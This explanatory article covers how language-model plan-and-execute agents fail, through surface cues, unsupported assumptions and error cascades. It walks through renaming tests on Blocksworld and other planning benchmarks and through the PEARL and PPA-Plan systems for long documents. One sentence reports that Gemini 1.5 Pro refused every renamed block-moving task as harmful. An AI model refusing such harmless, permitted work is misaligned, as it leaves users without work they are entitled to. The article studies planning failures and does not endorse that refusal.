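# Why language-model planners fail: surface cues, unsupported assumptions and error cascades

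## How a plan-and-execute agent works and where it can go wrong

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. An agent connects such a model to tools, such as a web browser, a search engine or a command line, so that its output has effects outside the conversation. A plan-and-execute agent writes a plan of several steps before acting, then carries it out and may revise it along the way. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023) used the name for a new feature of the company's agent-building software, to distinguish it from agents that choose one action at a time.

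Three kinds of failure recur in research on such plans. The model may choose a step because of a word in the task when the task's logic calls for a different one. The plan may depend on a fact that nobody has checked. An early mistake may spoil every later step that uses its result. Following a plan from the request to the answer shows where each failure can occur.

### Planner and executor

The planner is the language model, or the particular call to it, that writes the list of steps. It receives, as text, the user's request, some view of the starting situation, instructions about the form of the plan and, usually, a description of the tools. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The planner receives the request and the code of the opening web page, and returns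 two steps: go to the "Contributors" section, then identify the top contributor and follow that person.

The executor is the model or program that carries out the steps one after another. In Plan-and-Act, it is a second language model. It reads the request, the plan, the actions so far and the current page, then returns a single action, such as a click on a particular link. One step of the plan may take several actions.

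Designers disagree about how much the plan should specify. The Plan-and-Act prompt requires the planner to state what each step should achieve and leaves the clicks and keystrokes to the executor. The planner prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) requires a "decision-complete" plan, which leaves the executor no judgment calls, partly to keep it from asking the user questions. But a planner has to guess when it lacks the information to make a decision, so the same prompt instructs it to schedule a search before concluding that information is missing.

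### How one step's output reaches the next

Most plans contain steps that need results from earlier steps, so the planner has to refer to those results before they exist. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) solves this by storing each step's output under a label such as #E1, which later steps use wherever they need that output.

LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024) illustrates the method with a question about the statistics of the two Super Bowl quarterbacks. Step one searches for the teams and stores the result as #E1. Steps two and three ask a language model for the quarterback of each team in #E1 and store the names as #E2 and #E3. Steps four and five search for statistics on #E2 and #E3. When the plan runs, a program replaces each label with the stored text. Finally, a language model writes the answer from the collected results.

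The planner wrote all five steps without knowing which teams were playing. Its plan works only if #E1 contains two team names. If the search returned an article about ticket prices, the program would still paste that article into step two, because it substitutes text without checking it. Xu and colleagues describe the label as a place for "presumably correct evidence".

Other agents carry results forward by writing them into the plan, which then serves as a memory. In one worked example from Plan-and-Act, the task is to find the number of successful orders in each month of 2022. As the executor scrolls down the report, the planner copies the new figures into each updated plan. This copying can introduce errors. The last plan records 11 orders for November, but the executor's final message gives 5.

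### When the agent replans

Agents differ in when they go back to the planner, and some never do. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) describes a web agent that writes one plan from the request and a screenshot of the starting page, after which the executor has up to 30 actions to finish the task. In LangChain's 2024 design, the model either answers or writes a follow-up plan once the steps are done. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes one type of agent that plans all the way to the goal and replans only when the environment rejects an action. One version of Plan-and-Act replans after every executor step. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an agent in which the model may revise only the steps that have not been completed.

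Erdogan and colleagues give an example of how replanning can help. The task is to find the walking time from a museum to a library at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). The executor searches a map for "Library at CMU" and gets no results. Under a fixed plan, it would next review an empty list. The replanner instead changes the search to libraries near CMU. This also changes the question slightly, because the new plan ends with reporting the closest library found, which may not belong to the university.

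### Choosing one step at a time

Plan-and-execute agents are usually contrasted with ReAct, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced to interleave reasoning with action. The model writes a thought, which is reasoning that has no effect on the outside world, and then an action. The environment returns an observation. All three are added to the context, the text the model reads before its next move, and the loop starts again.

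In a ReAct run, the model chooses action a_t from the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), where each o is an observation and each a an action, so its fifth step can respond to the results of the first four. A planner that writes n steps at the start and never revises them chooses all of them from o_1 alone. Later steps can use the outputs of earlier ones through labels, but their form is already set.

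A ReAct agent may write a plan in its thoughts, but nothing obliges the model to follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes a hybrid in which the model first writes a plan, then runs an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan as context. So even when an agent's output contains a plan, the plan may not control what the agent does next.

### Why people plan first

One reason to plan every step in advance is coherence. A ReAct-style model reasons about one sub-problem at a time, and LangChain's 2024 article argues that writing out every step forces the model to think through the whole task. Huang and colleagues agree that full plans give global coherence, but add that early errors can corrupt the entire plan.

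Cost is another. Language-model services commonly charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, and a ReAct loop sends the whole history back to the model at every step. Say the fixed part of the prompt has F tokens and each step adds h more. Over k steps the model then reads

kF + h·k(k−1)/2

tokens of input, by the derivation Xu and colleagues give. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. ReWOO needs one call to plan and one to compose the answer, so it reads roughly 2F + kh. With a fixed prompt of 1,000 tokens, 200 tokens per step and ten steps, that is 19,000 tokens against about 4,000.

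The saving depends on the agent's design, though. When LangChain launched its first plan-and-execute agent in 2023, it warned that planning first would take more model calls. In a 2024 article, it promised savings if a tool alone, or a smaller model, could handle the individual steps. An agent that replans after every action loses much of the saving.

The last reason is that a person can read a plan before the agent carries it out. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has a plan mode in which the model can read files but not change them while it prepares a proposal, and can ask the user questions instead of guessing (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the plan mode of the coding agent Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini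 Apps* describes a research plan that the user can edit before the search begins. Reading the plan is a real but partial safeguard, because the plan often lists the steps without the facts they depend on.

### What makes a plan valid

Researchers use definitions from automated planning, a branch of AI older than language models, to say exactly when a plan is wrong. The definitions below follow *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023).

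A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A goal is a condition on the final state. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the agent reaches it and the final state satisfies the goal.

The standard notation for all this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain, a PDDL description has two parts. The domain file defines the types of object, their possible relationships and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Here is one action from Blocksworld, a classic test domain in which a hand moves blocks around on a table:

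```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (and (clear ?ob) (on-table ?ob) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?ob)
               (not (clear ?ob)) (not (on-table ?ob))
               (not (arm-empty))))
```

The variable ?ob stands for any block. The hand can pick up a block if the block is clear (nothing is on top of it), the block is on the table, and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, and those three conditions are no longer true. A separate action, unstack, lifts a clear block off another block.

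Now take three blocks. A is on B, while B and C stand on the table. The goal is to have B on A. This plan of four actions is valid:

| Action | What must hold first | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack A from B | A is on B, A is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A; B and C are clear on the table |
| Put A down | Hand holds A | All three blocks are clear on the table; hand is empty |
| Pick up B | B is clear and on the table, hand is empty | Hand holds B; A and C are clear on the table |
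| Stack B on A | Hand holds B, A is clear | B is on A; C is on the table; hand is empty |

The shorter plan of picking up B and stacking it on A fails at the first action, because A is sitting on B and so B is not clear. This plan is tempting because it matches the goal almost word for word and consists of the last two actions of the valid plan.

A plan can also fail because it doesn't reach the goal, even if every action in it can be executed. Unstacking A and putting it down, for example, leaves all three blocks on the table, when the goal was to have B on A. A plan that first picks up C and puts it down again before reaching the goal is wasteful but still valid, because a valid plan doesn't have to be the shortest. Given the rules, a validator (a program that checks plans mechanically) can determine all of this by going through the actions one at a time.

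### A plan with no formal rules

Most requests to an agent come without a PDDL file. Suppose someone asks about a long story, "How many times did Mara save her brother?", and the planner, which has not read the story, writes this:

1. Find the passages that contain the word "save" in any form. Store them as #E1.
2. Make a list with one entry for each passage in #E1. Store it as #E2.
3. Count the entries in #E2. Store the number as #E3.
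4. Answer with #E3.

In the story, Mara rescues her brother three times: she drags him out of a frozen river, talks a guard into releasing him, and saves him from a fire. The word "rescue" appears only in the fire scene and in a scene where the brother saves Mara from a dog. The search therefore returns those two passages, the list has two entries, the count is two, and the agent answers "two".

The example is invented, but *PPA-Plan* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) describes the same kind of fault in PEARL, an earlier system that plans answers to questions about long documents.

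The problem starts with a surface cue, which is wording that suggests a step the task's logic doesn't require. Here the cue is the keyword "save". The question is about who did what to whom, but a keyword search only matches spelling.

The search is good enough only if every rescue in the story uses the word and Mara is the rescuer whenever the word appears. Each of these is an unsupported assumption, meaning something the plan depends on that nobody has stated, observed or validly inferred. The plan mentions neither, so a user who read its four steps before approving them could easily miss both. Both are false in this story. The agent misses two real rescues because of the first assumption and wrongly counts one because of the second.

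This causes an error cascade, a series of steps that go wrong because they inherit data or state affected by an earlier error. The list is drawn correctly from the wrong passages and its items are counted correctly, so rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

The block plan's failure is visible because the environment rejects the action when the hand cannot pick up B. An agent that replans after a rejection can then try again. In the Mara plan every step succeeds, so the same agent would never return to the planner. Even a correct answer would not show that the plan was sound. If the story had no guard, the true number of rescues would be two, and the faulty plan's answer of two would be correct.

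Each of these three failures can occur without the other two. In the block example, the task description includes the fact that A is on B, so a planner that copies the wording of the goal goes wrong even though no information is missing. Xu and colleagues describe plans that look up a person on Wikipedia and then extract the person's age from the result. No misleading keyword is involved, but the plans assume that the page gives an age, which it may not. A cascade can begin under a sound plan if the executor miscopies a figure that later steps use. In the Mara plan, the three failures are connected, since the keyword prompts the search, the search is adequate only under the two assumptions, and the later steps rely on its results, including any errors. A cascade can also produce a new unsupported assumption. If an agent replans with "two rescues" already in its record, the next plan may treat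 that number as an established fact.

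## Testing whether a planner follows the logic of a task or its wording

A planner that answers the three-block task with "pick up B, stack B on A" has probably copied the wording of the goal. But one bad plan is weak evidence of that, because the planner may have overlooked the block on top of B. A correct plan is also weak evidence that the planner followed the rules, because the model's training text may contain the same four actions in the same order. Researchers therefore change every name in a task but keep its rules the same. A planner that works from the rules should do about as well as before.

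### The renaming test

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, published the tools that much of this work uses: a program that generates random tasks, another that translates them between PDDL and plain English, and a validator. Later studies tightened the procedure, which now runs roughly like this:

1. Generate new tasks, because a model may have seen published ones in training. Record their size.
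2. Confirm that each task has a solution. A classical planner, a search program that works directly on PDDL, can do this.
3. Replace the name of every action, object and predicate (a property or relation, such as "clear" or "on"). Use the same replacement throughout and never give two things the same new name.
4. Leave the rest of the prompt alone, except for the name of the domain. The prompt that Corrêa and colleagues use, for example, mentions "blocksworld" in its opening lines.
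5. Run both versions on the same model with the same settings and output limit.
6. Translate the renamed plans back and check all plans with the validator.
7. Compare the two success rates, task by task if possible.

Comparing each plan with a reference plan would reject valid plans that contain unnecessary actions. In one PlanBench example, the validator accepts a GPT-4 plan with six actions, although the reference plan has four.

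PlanBench can replace the names in a planning problem with misleading English words or with random strings of letters and digits. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading words. Neither replacement affects a classical planner, which never uses the meaning of a name.

### The three blocks under new names

Here is the pick-up action from the previous section with random strings in place of its names:

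```
(:action qx7
  :parameters (?v)
  :precondition (and (m3k ?v) (t9d ?v) (w2f))
  :effect (and (h5r ?v)
               (not (m3k ?v)) (not (t9d ?v))
               (not (w2f))))
```

Blocks A, B and C become k51, r08 and d37. "On" becomes y2c, so the goal of having B on A is written (y2c r08 k51). The actions unstack, put-down and stack become j4p, z8n and b6u.

A planner can still find the plan by working backwards from the goal. Only b6u makes a y2c fact true, and b6u r08 k51 needs h5r r08 first. The action qx7 r08 would make h5r r08 true, but it needs m3k r08, which is not among the starting facts. The action j4p k51 r08 makes m3k r08 true. It also makes w2f false, and qx7 needs w2f, so z8n k51 has to come next to restore w2f. The result is j4p k51 r08, z8n k51, qx7 r08, b6u r08 k51, the same four-action plan as before.

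A planner can no longer guess the action from the goal's wording, because only the action's list of effects links y2c and b6u. Misleading words go further by conflicting with the rules. For example, renaming unstack "glue" would suggest the opposite of what the action does.

### Why training on text might favour familiar plans

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. For a text of n tokens, training raises the product

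P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

No term in this product represents whether an action's preconditions are met. If "stack" usually follows "pick up" in the training text, a model can lower its training loss by predicting "stack" without checking whether the action is possible. But tracking the blocks would also help it predict the next action, so the training objective alone does not determine whether a model learns the word pattern or learns to track the blocks.

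Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that language models rely on "approximate retrieval", rebuilding a likely continuation word by word, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. He calls them "n-gram models on steroids", after the simple programs that guess each word from the few before it. GPT-4 did somewhat better on planning tasks than its predecessors, but it could have done so by retrieving from a larger body of text. His group therefore renamed the tasks to make retrieval less effective and see how much of the performance remained. Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) had similarly attributed the models' strength to finding patterns rather than to "first-principles simulations over world models". They still expected such models to be useful for suggesting plausible plans that another program could check.

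One training experiment produced what looks like fairly pure retrieval. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) trained a small open model, Qwen2-7B, on thousands of tasks and their plans from eight domains. The trained model wrote valid plans for 98.5% of new Blocksworld tasks that were as long as those in training, which needed at most 16 actions, but for only 13.5% of tasks that needed 17 to 32. None of its plans for renamed tasks were valid or even executable. The model often repeated irrelevant actions from its training domains and ignored the rules it was given.

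*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) tests what models represent internally after training on valid plans. The models' internal activations encoded whether an action was valid and some facts about the state, sometimes even when their output probabilities failed to separate valid actions from invalid ones. Training on random walks, which cover more of the possible states, improved the results. So imitating plans can teach a model part of the rules, even if the model doesn't always use them when it writes a plan.

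### From GPT-4 to o1

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested several models on 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, and on the same tasks with misleading names. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of the plain tasks and 26 of the renamed ones. Without the example, it solved one renamed task. LLaMA 3.1 405B, the best of the older models on plain tasks, solved 376 of them and 5 of the renamed ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro returned only refusals for the renamed tasks, on the grounds that a response would be harmful, although the tasks were still about moving blocks.

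OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, did much better than earlier models. It was an early reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. It solved 587 of the plain tasks and 317 of those with misleading names. The misleading names had been public for some time and might have been in its training data, so the researchers also made a version that used random strings instead. o1-preview solved 224 of those tasks.

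| Model | Plain names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one example | 34.3% | 4.3% | – |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B, no example | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-mini, no example | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview, no example | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

The figure for o1-mini on random strings comes from a longer study by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024). *Planning in Strawberry Fields* also found a large gap outside Blocksworld. In Logistics, a delivery domain, o1-preview solved 94% of 200 plain tasks but 52% of the tasks with random names.

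The drop from 52.8% to 37.3% is hard to interpret because the prompts with random strings also switched to a full PDDL description. The gap between plain and renamed tasks is too large for the change in format alone to explain, but the figures don't show that random strings are harder than misleading words.

The researchers now described o1 as an "approximate reasoner", in contrast to earlier models, which they called "approximate retrievers", but they remained unimpressed by its reliability. The o1-preview model solved only 23.6% of 110 larger tasks, which used plain names and needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 small tasks in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview averaged 40 seconds per task with plain names and 111 seconds with random names.

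### The 2026 results

Corrêa and colleagues used far harder tasks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, 360 in all. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks. In other domains, robots paint floor tiles, an elevator delivers passengers, vehicles deliver packages, and someone makes sandwiches for children with allergies. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. Its prompt contained the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a short checklist of rules. In the renamed version, random strings replaced all action, predicate and object names.

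For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners for up to 30 minutes per task. The strongest, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track at the 2023 competition.

| Planner | Solved, plain names | Solved, random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
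| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The GPT-4 results no longer describe current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best classical planner on plain tasks and came within three tasks of it when every name was scrambled. However, the comparison depends on the time limit and does not account for computing resources. The classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory to run.

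The results also differed widely between domains. In Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 solved tasks to 3, but in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts, it fell only from 38 to 34. The language models did especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Spanner. The overall percentage is therefore not a reliable guide to how an agent will perform on varied tasks.

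Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop is small enough that chance may account for much of it. The model solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with plain ones, and Gemini 3 Pro gained four in Blocksworld. Random strings are unlikely to have helped, so differences of about this size probably come from running each task only once. The losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are much larger.

### When the model recognises the task anyway

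Renaming leaves a task's structure intact, so a model may still recognise the task. The written reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that it often did. For example, it concluded that a task in which an agent pushes things on a grid was Sokoban, a well-known box-pushing puzzle. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport in this way. It could then draw on whatever it had learned about those domains, which renaming is meant to prevent.

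The four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro never identified (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner) are therefore the better test. The number of tasks it solved there fell by 4, 1, 1 and 1, taking the total from 141 to 134. In the four domains it did recognise, the total also fell by seven, from 104 to 97. If the model had depended on recalling the domain, it should have lost more tasks where it failed to recall it.

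This is good evidence, but a model may recognise a domain without writing its name down. Childsnack and Spanner are also repetitive, so a planner can do well on them with a simple routine. Corrêa and colleagues report the inspection only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear how much recognition helped GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1.

### What a drop can mean

A model could score lower on the renamed tasks for several reasons. It may have relied on memorised plans that the new names no longer trigger. It may be able to plan but have lost useful hints, since a reader can use the word "holding" to work out what "pick-up" does before reaching the list of effects. Strange strings may also be awkward to handle. A string such as h5r may split into several tokens, and a model that mixes up two of them makes a copying error even if it can plan.

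#### Memorised plans

The evidence for memorised plans is strongest for the older models. It includes the experiment with Qwen2-7B and a test in which Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the key to the misleading names in the prompt. Language models translate well, so GPT-4 could have translated the task into ordinary Blocksworld and solved it about as often as it solved the original. Its score rose only to 10%, so missing meanings can't have been the whole problem. GPT-4 seems to have been unable to combine translating with solving Blocksworld, though it could do each separately.

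Failed plans offer another clue. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, tried to repair them by consistently swapping object names and rotating the order of the steps. Such changes should often work if the model has reproduced a plan for a similar task. On tasks that needed only two actions, the repairs raised the success rate of models from 2025 by a relative 27.6%. In a 2026 revision of the study, which tested newer models including GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, the gain was 11.1%. On six-action tasks, the gain fell from 13.5% to zero. The newer models still fail, but their failures look less like plans reproduced from similar tasks.

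Memorised plans are also a poor explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, since its training data probably contained no plans for these particular tasks. It may well have memorised a method. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement, a well-known strategy that works for any number of blocks. But applying that method to a new arrangement still requires keeping track of where each block is.

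#### Lost or misleading meaning

If names serve as hints, models should need more reasoning without them, and reasoning models do. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more on renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, so it may have failed some of these tasks because it ran out of tokens. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld task, much more than for an ordinary Blocksworld task, and links the extra text to the model adapting to the new names as it reasons.

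Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, compared random English words with names chosen to mislead the model. On simple tasks that require finding a key and opening a locked door, DeepSeek-R1 solved 83% with the original names, 73% with random words and 14% with the most misleading names. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 93%, 57% and 16%. Misleading names evidently do more harm than random words, and retrieval alone doesn't explain the gap, because both kinds of replacement make a memorised plan equally hard to match. The pattern was weaker in Blocksworld, where o4-mini scored 44% with random words and 40% with the most misleading names.

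The same researchers then asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each name from the rules. It got most of them right, even in vocabularies in which it had failed to plan. When they rewrote the tasks with its guesses, it solved most of them. The model could evidently work out the rules, but often failed to do so while also planning. The familiar names might also have helped it recall memorised plans, so this result does not rule out retrieval. It does suggest trying separate calls for translation and planning when an agent has to work with cryptic names, such as the column names of an old database. GPT-4 was given the key and the task in one prompt, which may partly explain why the key helped so little.

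#### Awkward strings

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found that renaming caused only a mild loss overall across 35 games. Models did better with random strings than with dictionary words or generic placeholders, which is evidence against awkward strings being the main problem. The suggested explanation is that random strings are easy to tell apart and carry no false meaning. Obadinma and Zhu also checked whether the harmful names were improbable text or made the prompts too long, and found that neither was the main cause.

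Still, copying errors do occur. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the predicates and actions of the same 40 Blocksworld tasks in stages. The older model Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5% with no names changed, 62.5% with a quarter changed, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them. It never refused a task, and its additional failures were a mix of malformed actions and actions whose preconditions didn't hold. Malformed actions may well be copying errors, while unmet preconditions are planning failures, so separate counts would have made the cause clearer. With 40 tasks, the fall from 27 solved to 16 is also rather uncertain. The 95% intervals are 52% to 80% with no names changed and 26% to 55% with all of them changed.

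Memorised plans remain a plausible explanation of the collapse in the models of 2023 and early 2024. For recent reasoning models, the better explanation is that names act as hints. Those models can manage without the hints by doing extra reasoning, but bad hints can still mislead them.

### Order, format and examples

Like the names in a task, the order in which a prompt lists its facts should make no difference, and a tester can check this by shuffling them. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn used shuffling in training, reordering the action descriptions, the conditions, and the facts about the starting state and the goal. In two domains that were new to the model, the share of plans that would run from start to finish rose from 20.1% to 75.5%. The original model had apparently learned to rely on the position of items in the text. However, none of the improved plans reached the goal, and the score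 on renamed tasks stayed at zero.

Armony and colleagues cite Lal and colleagues (2024), who found that swapping two independent steps in a plan changed models' answers to questions about the plan, even though the swap doesn't affect the plan's logic.

A worked example can also act as a surface cue. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, adding a worked example to the prompt lowered the score of LLaMA 3.1 405B on plain Blocksworld from 62.6% to 47.3%, and that of Claude 3 Opus from 59.3% to 48.1%. PlanBench has a separate set of tasks that express the same goal in different ways, which comes closest to a paraphrase test. A developer can easily build a similar test by writing each request in several ways, running them all, and looking for tasks where the plan is valid for one phrasing and invalid for another.

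Format also affects performance, and results from the newest models reverse an earlier finding. In 2024 the PlanBench researchers reported that ordinary language models did better with plain English than with PDDL. The 2026 revision by Armony and colleagues covers eight models, from small open ones to GPT 6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Given one example, these models produced valid plans in 58% of cases overall with PDDL, but in only 23% with plain English. In Satellite, one of the study's domains, the rates were 57% and 10%.

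These differences are probably too large to be real differences in planning. The researchers discarded 5,479 of the 16,000 planned runs because they gave no usable plan, so the formats may differ in which tasks remained. In Satellite, three quite different models (GPT 6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each succeeded 39% of the time across the four prompt types, which may point to a problem in the English prompts or in the program that reads the answers. GPT 6 Sol's plans obeyed every precondition in 97% of cases there, so nearly all its failures in Satellite came from missing the goal. Someone testing an agent would do well to compare formats before attributing failures to the planner.

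None of these runs used renamed tasks. The renaming results above go only as far as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so how much GPT 6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8 relies on names is still unknown.

### Keeping the words and changing the logic

The opposite test makes the task impossible while barely changing the wording. If the three-block task also required A to be on B, no plan could satisfy both conditions. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati made 100 Blocksworld tasks impossible by adding one such condition to each goal. The o1-preview model correctly called 27 of them unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19, and gave a complete but wrong plan for the other 54. With random names, it wrote complete plans for 79% of the impossible tasks and declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

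The model may have been following the familiar wording, but the task is also harder in itself. A planner can show that a goal is reachable by finding one plan, but it has to rule out every possible sequence of actions to show that the goal is unreachable.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that these are two distinct abilities. Operational reasoning means deciding whether an action is possible now and what it would change. Structural enumeration means working out what can be reached at all and what every plan must pass through. In the three-block task, noticing that the hand can't pick up B yet is operational reasoning, while seeing that the hand must hold B at some point in any valid plan is structural enumeration.

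The evidence comes from 1,040 questions of eight types, which the researchers gave to open models of the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. They compared statistical models that explain the pattern of right and wrong answers with one, two, three or four underlying abilities. Two gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, in the form

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where each θ is the model's level of one ability, each b is how much of it the question demands, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on the operational part and 20% on the structural part answers correctly 19% of the time.

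Operational reasoning improved with larger models and longer reasoning, while structural enumeration barely changed. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-27B could use a complete list of what was reachable but could not reliably produce one. It answered 56.9% of reachability questions correctly by ordinary reasoning and 70% when the prompt included the list. When it had to write a program to produce the list itself, it got 35.4%, mostly because the program described the task wrongly or searched it incorrectly.

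The form of the question also mattered. On questions about which actions could ever become possible, models were right 2.9% of the time when they had to name the answer. They scored above 60% on yes-or-no versions, though guessing would get many of those right.

The largest model in the study has 27 billion parameters, so the gap may be smaller in today's frontier models. The names "operational" and "structural" are the researchers' interpretation of a statistical pattern. But the result exposes a weakness in the usual renaming test. Every task has a solution, so a planner that never detects an impossible request can still get a perfect score. A test set for an agent should therefore include some impossible tasks, under both plain and changed names, without marking them as impossible.

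## Planning answers to questions about long documents

A Blocksworld prompt contains every fact the planner needs, but for a question about a long story, the facts are in the story, which the planner may never have seen. The planner then has to guess what the story contains, and no validator can check the guess. PEARL and its successor PPA-Plan both plan this way.

### How PEARL works

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PEARL*, divided the work into three stages and used GPT-4 for all of them.

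The model first builds a list of actions. The researchers wrote seven by hand, such as SUMMARIZE and FIND_REASON. They gave GPT-4 the training questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories, and had it propose more actions for answering them. This produced 407 actions, too many for GPT-4's context of 8,000 tokens, so the model merged and generalised them until 81 were left. Each action is written like a function in a computer program but stands for an English instruction rather than code. For example, FIND_EVENT(CTX, X) stands for an instruction to find the event involving X in the document (CTX).

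Next, the model writes a plan for a new question. For "Why does Simon look for a bottle of aspirin?" it has two steps:

```
1. aspirin_event = FIND_EVENT(CTX, "look for...")
2. aspirin_reason = FIND_BEHAVIOR_REASON(CTX, aspirin_event)
```

The names on the left work like ReWOO's labels. The planner's prompt contains the question, the action list and some example plans, but not the story, which leaves more room for examples. A parser checks the plan's format and returns an error message if something is wrong, and GPT-4 tries again. If GPT-4 keeps failing, it answers the question without a plan.

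Finally, the model executes the steps one at a time. For each step it receives the entire document, the definition of the action and the results of earlier steps. In the example, it finds that Simon has a hangover from drinking too much beer. Because the model rereads the story at every step, it could notice an earlier mistake, but the prompt contains no instruction to look for one.

### PEARL's results with GPT-4

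Sun and colleagues tested PEARL on 1,000 QuALITY questions. Human annotators had rated 698 of them as requiring a large part of the text to answer. The researchers hid the answer options, let the model write a free-form answer, and then had GPT-4 match that answer to one of the options.

| Method (GPT-4) | Needs much of the text | Needs little of it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.3% | 79.1% | 68.8% |
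| Chain of thought | 65.9% | 77.2% | 69.3% |
| PEARL plan in the prompt, not executed | 67.3% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| PEARL | 70.9% | 77.8% | 73.0% |

Chain of thought means asking the model to reason step by step before it answers. PEARL's gain came entirely from questions that needed much of the text. The plan seemed to help a little even when it wasn't executed, but that difference could be due to chance. PEARL used about 4.4 times as many prompt tokens as a direct answer.

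The gains varied by question type. On questions of the form "which of these is not a reason for…", accuracy rose from 53% to 70%. On the 49 questions about numbers, accuracy was 67% with PEARL and 78% with direct answers. That difference is only about five questions, so it doesn't show that planning hurts counting, but there is no sign that it helps either. PEARL did get some counts right. When asked how many wives a character named Dan Merrol has, GPT-4 on its own listed six names. With PEARL, it correctly answered one, because it used a later passage revealing that his memories of several wives came from the donors of parts of his brain.

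Sun and colleagues also examined 40 wrong answers. They blamed the plan for 7 and its execution for 22. In 5 cases the answer was right but GPT-4 matched it to the wrong option, and the other 6 mostly involved questions that are hard to answer without seeing the options. One of the bad plans, for a question about whether the tone of a passage shifts, compared the beginning with the end and so missed the changes in between.

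That fault is hard to see without reading the text. Human reviewers judged over 97% of PEARL's plans correct, but they had not read the stories, and the researchers think this inflated the figure.

### Two failures with a smaller model

Kim and colleagues later ran PEARL with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4, and described two of its failures on QuALITY. When a question asked for a count, PEARL matched keywords and ignored who had performed each action, the same fault as in the plan for the Mara question. On another question, PEARL supplied a motive for a murder although the document contained no evidence for one.

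The second failure probably also starts with the question's wording. A question about why someone committed a murder suggests that the text gives a reason, so the planner writes a step to find it. The executor is then instructed to report a reason that the text doesn't give. PEARL's execution prompt has no instruction for that case. In the prompt they wrote for their ReAct comparison, Kim and colleagues tell the model to reply "Information not found."

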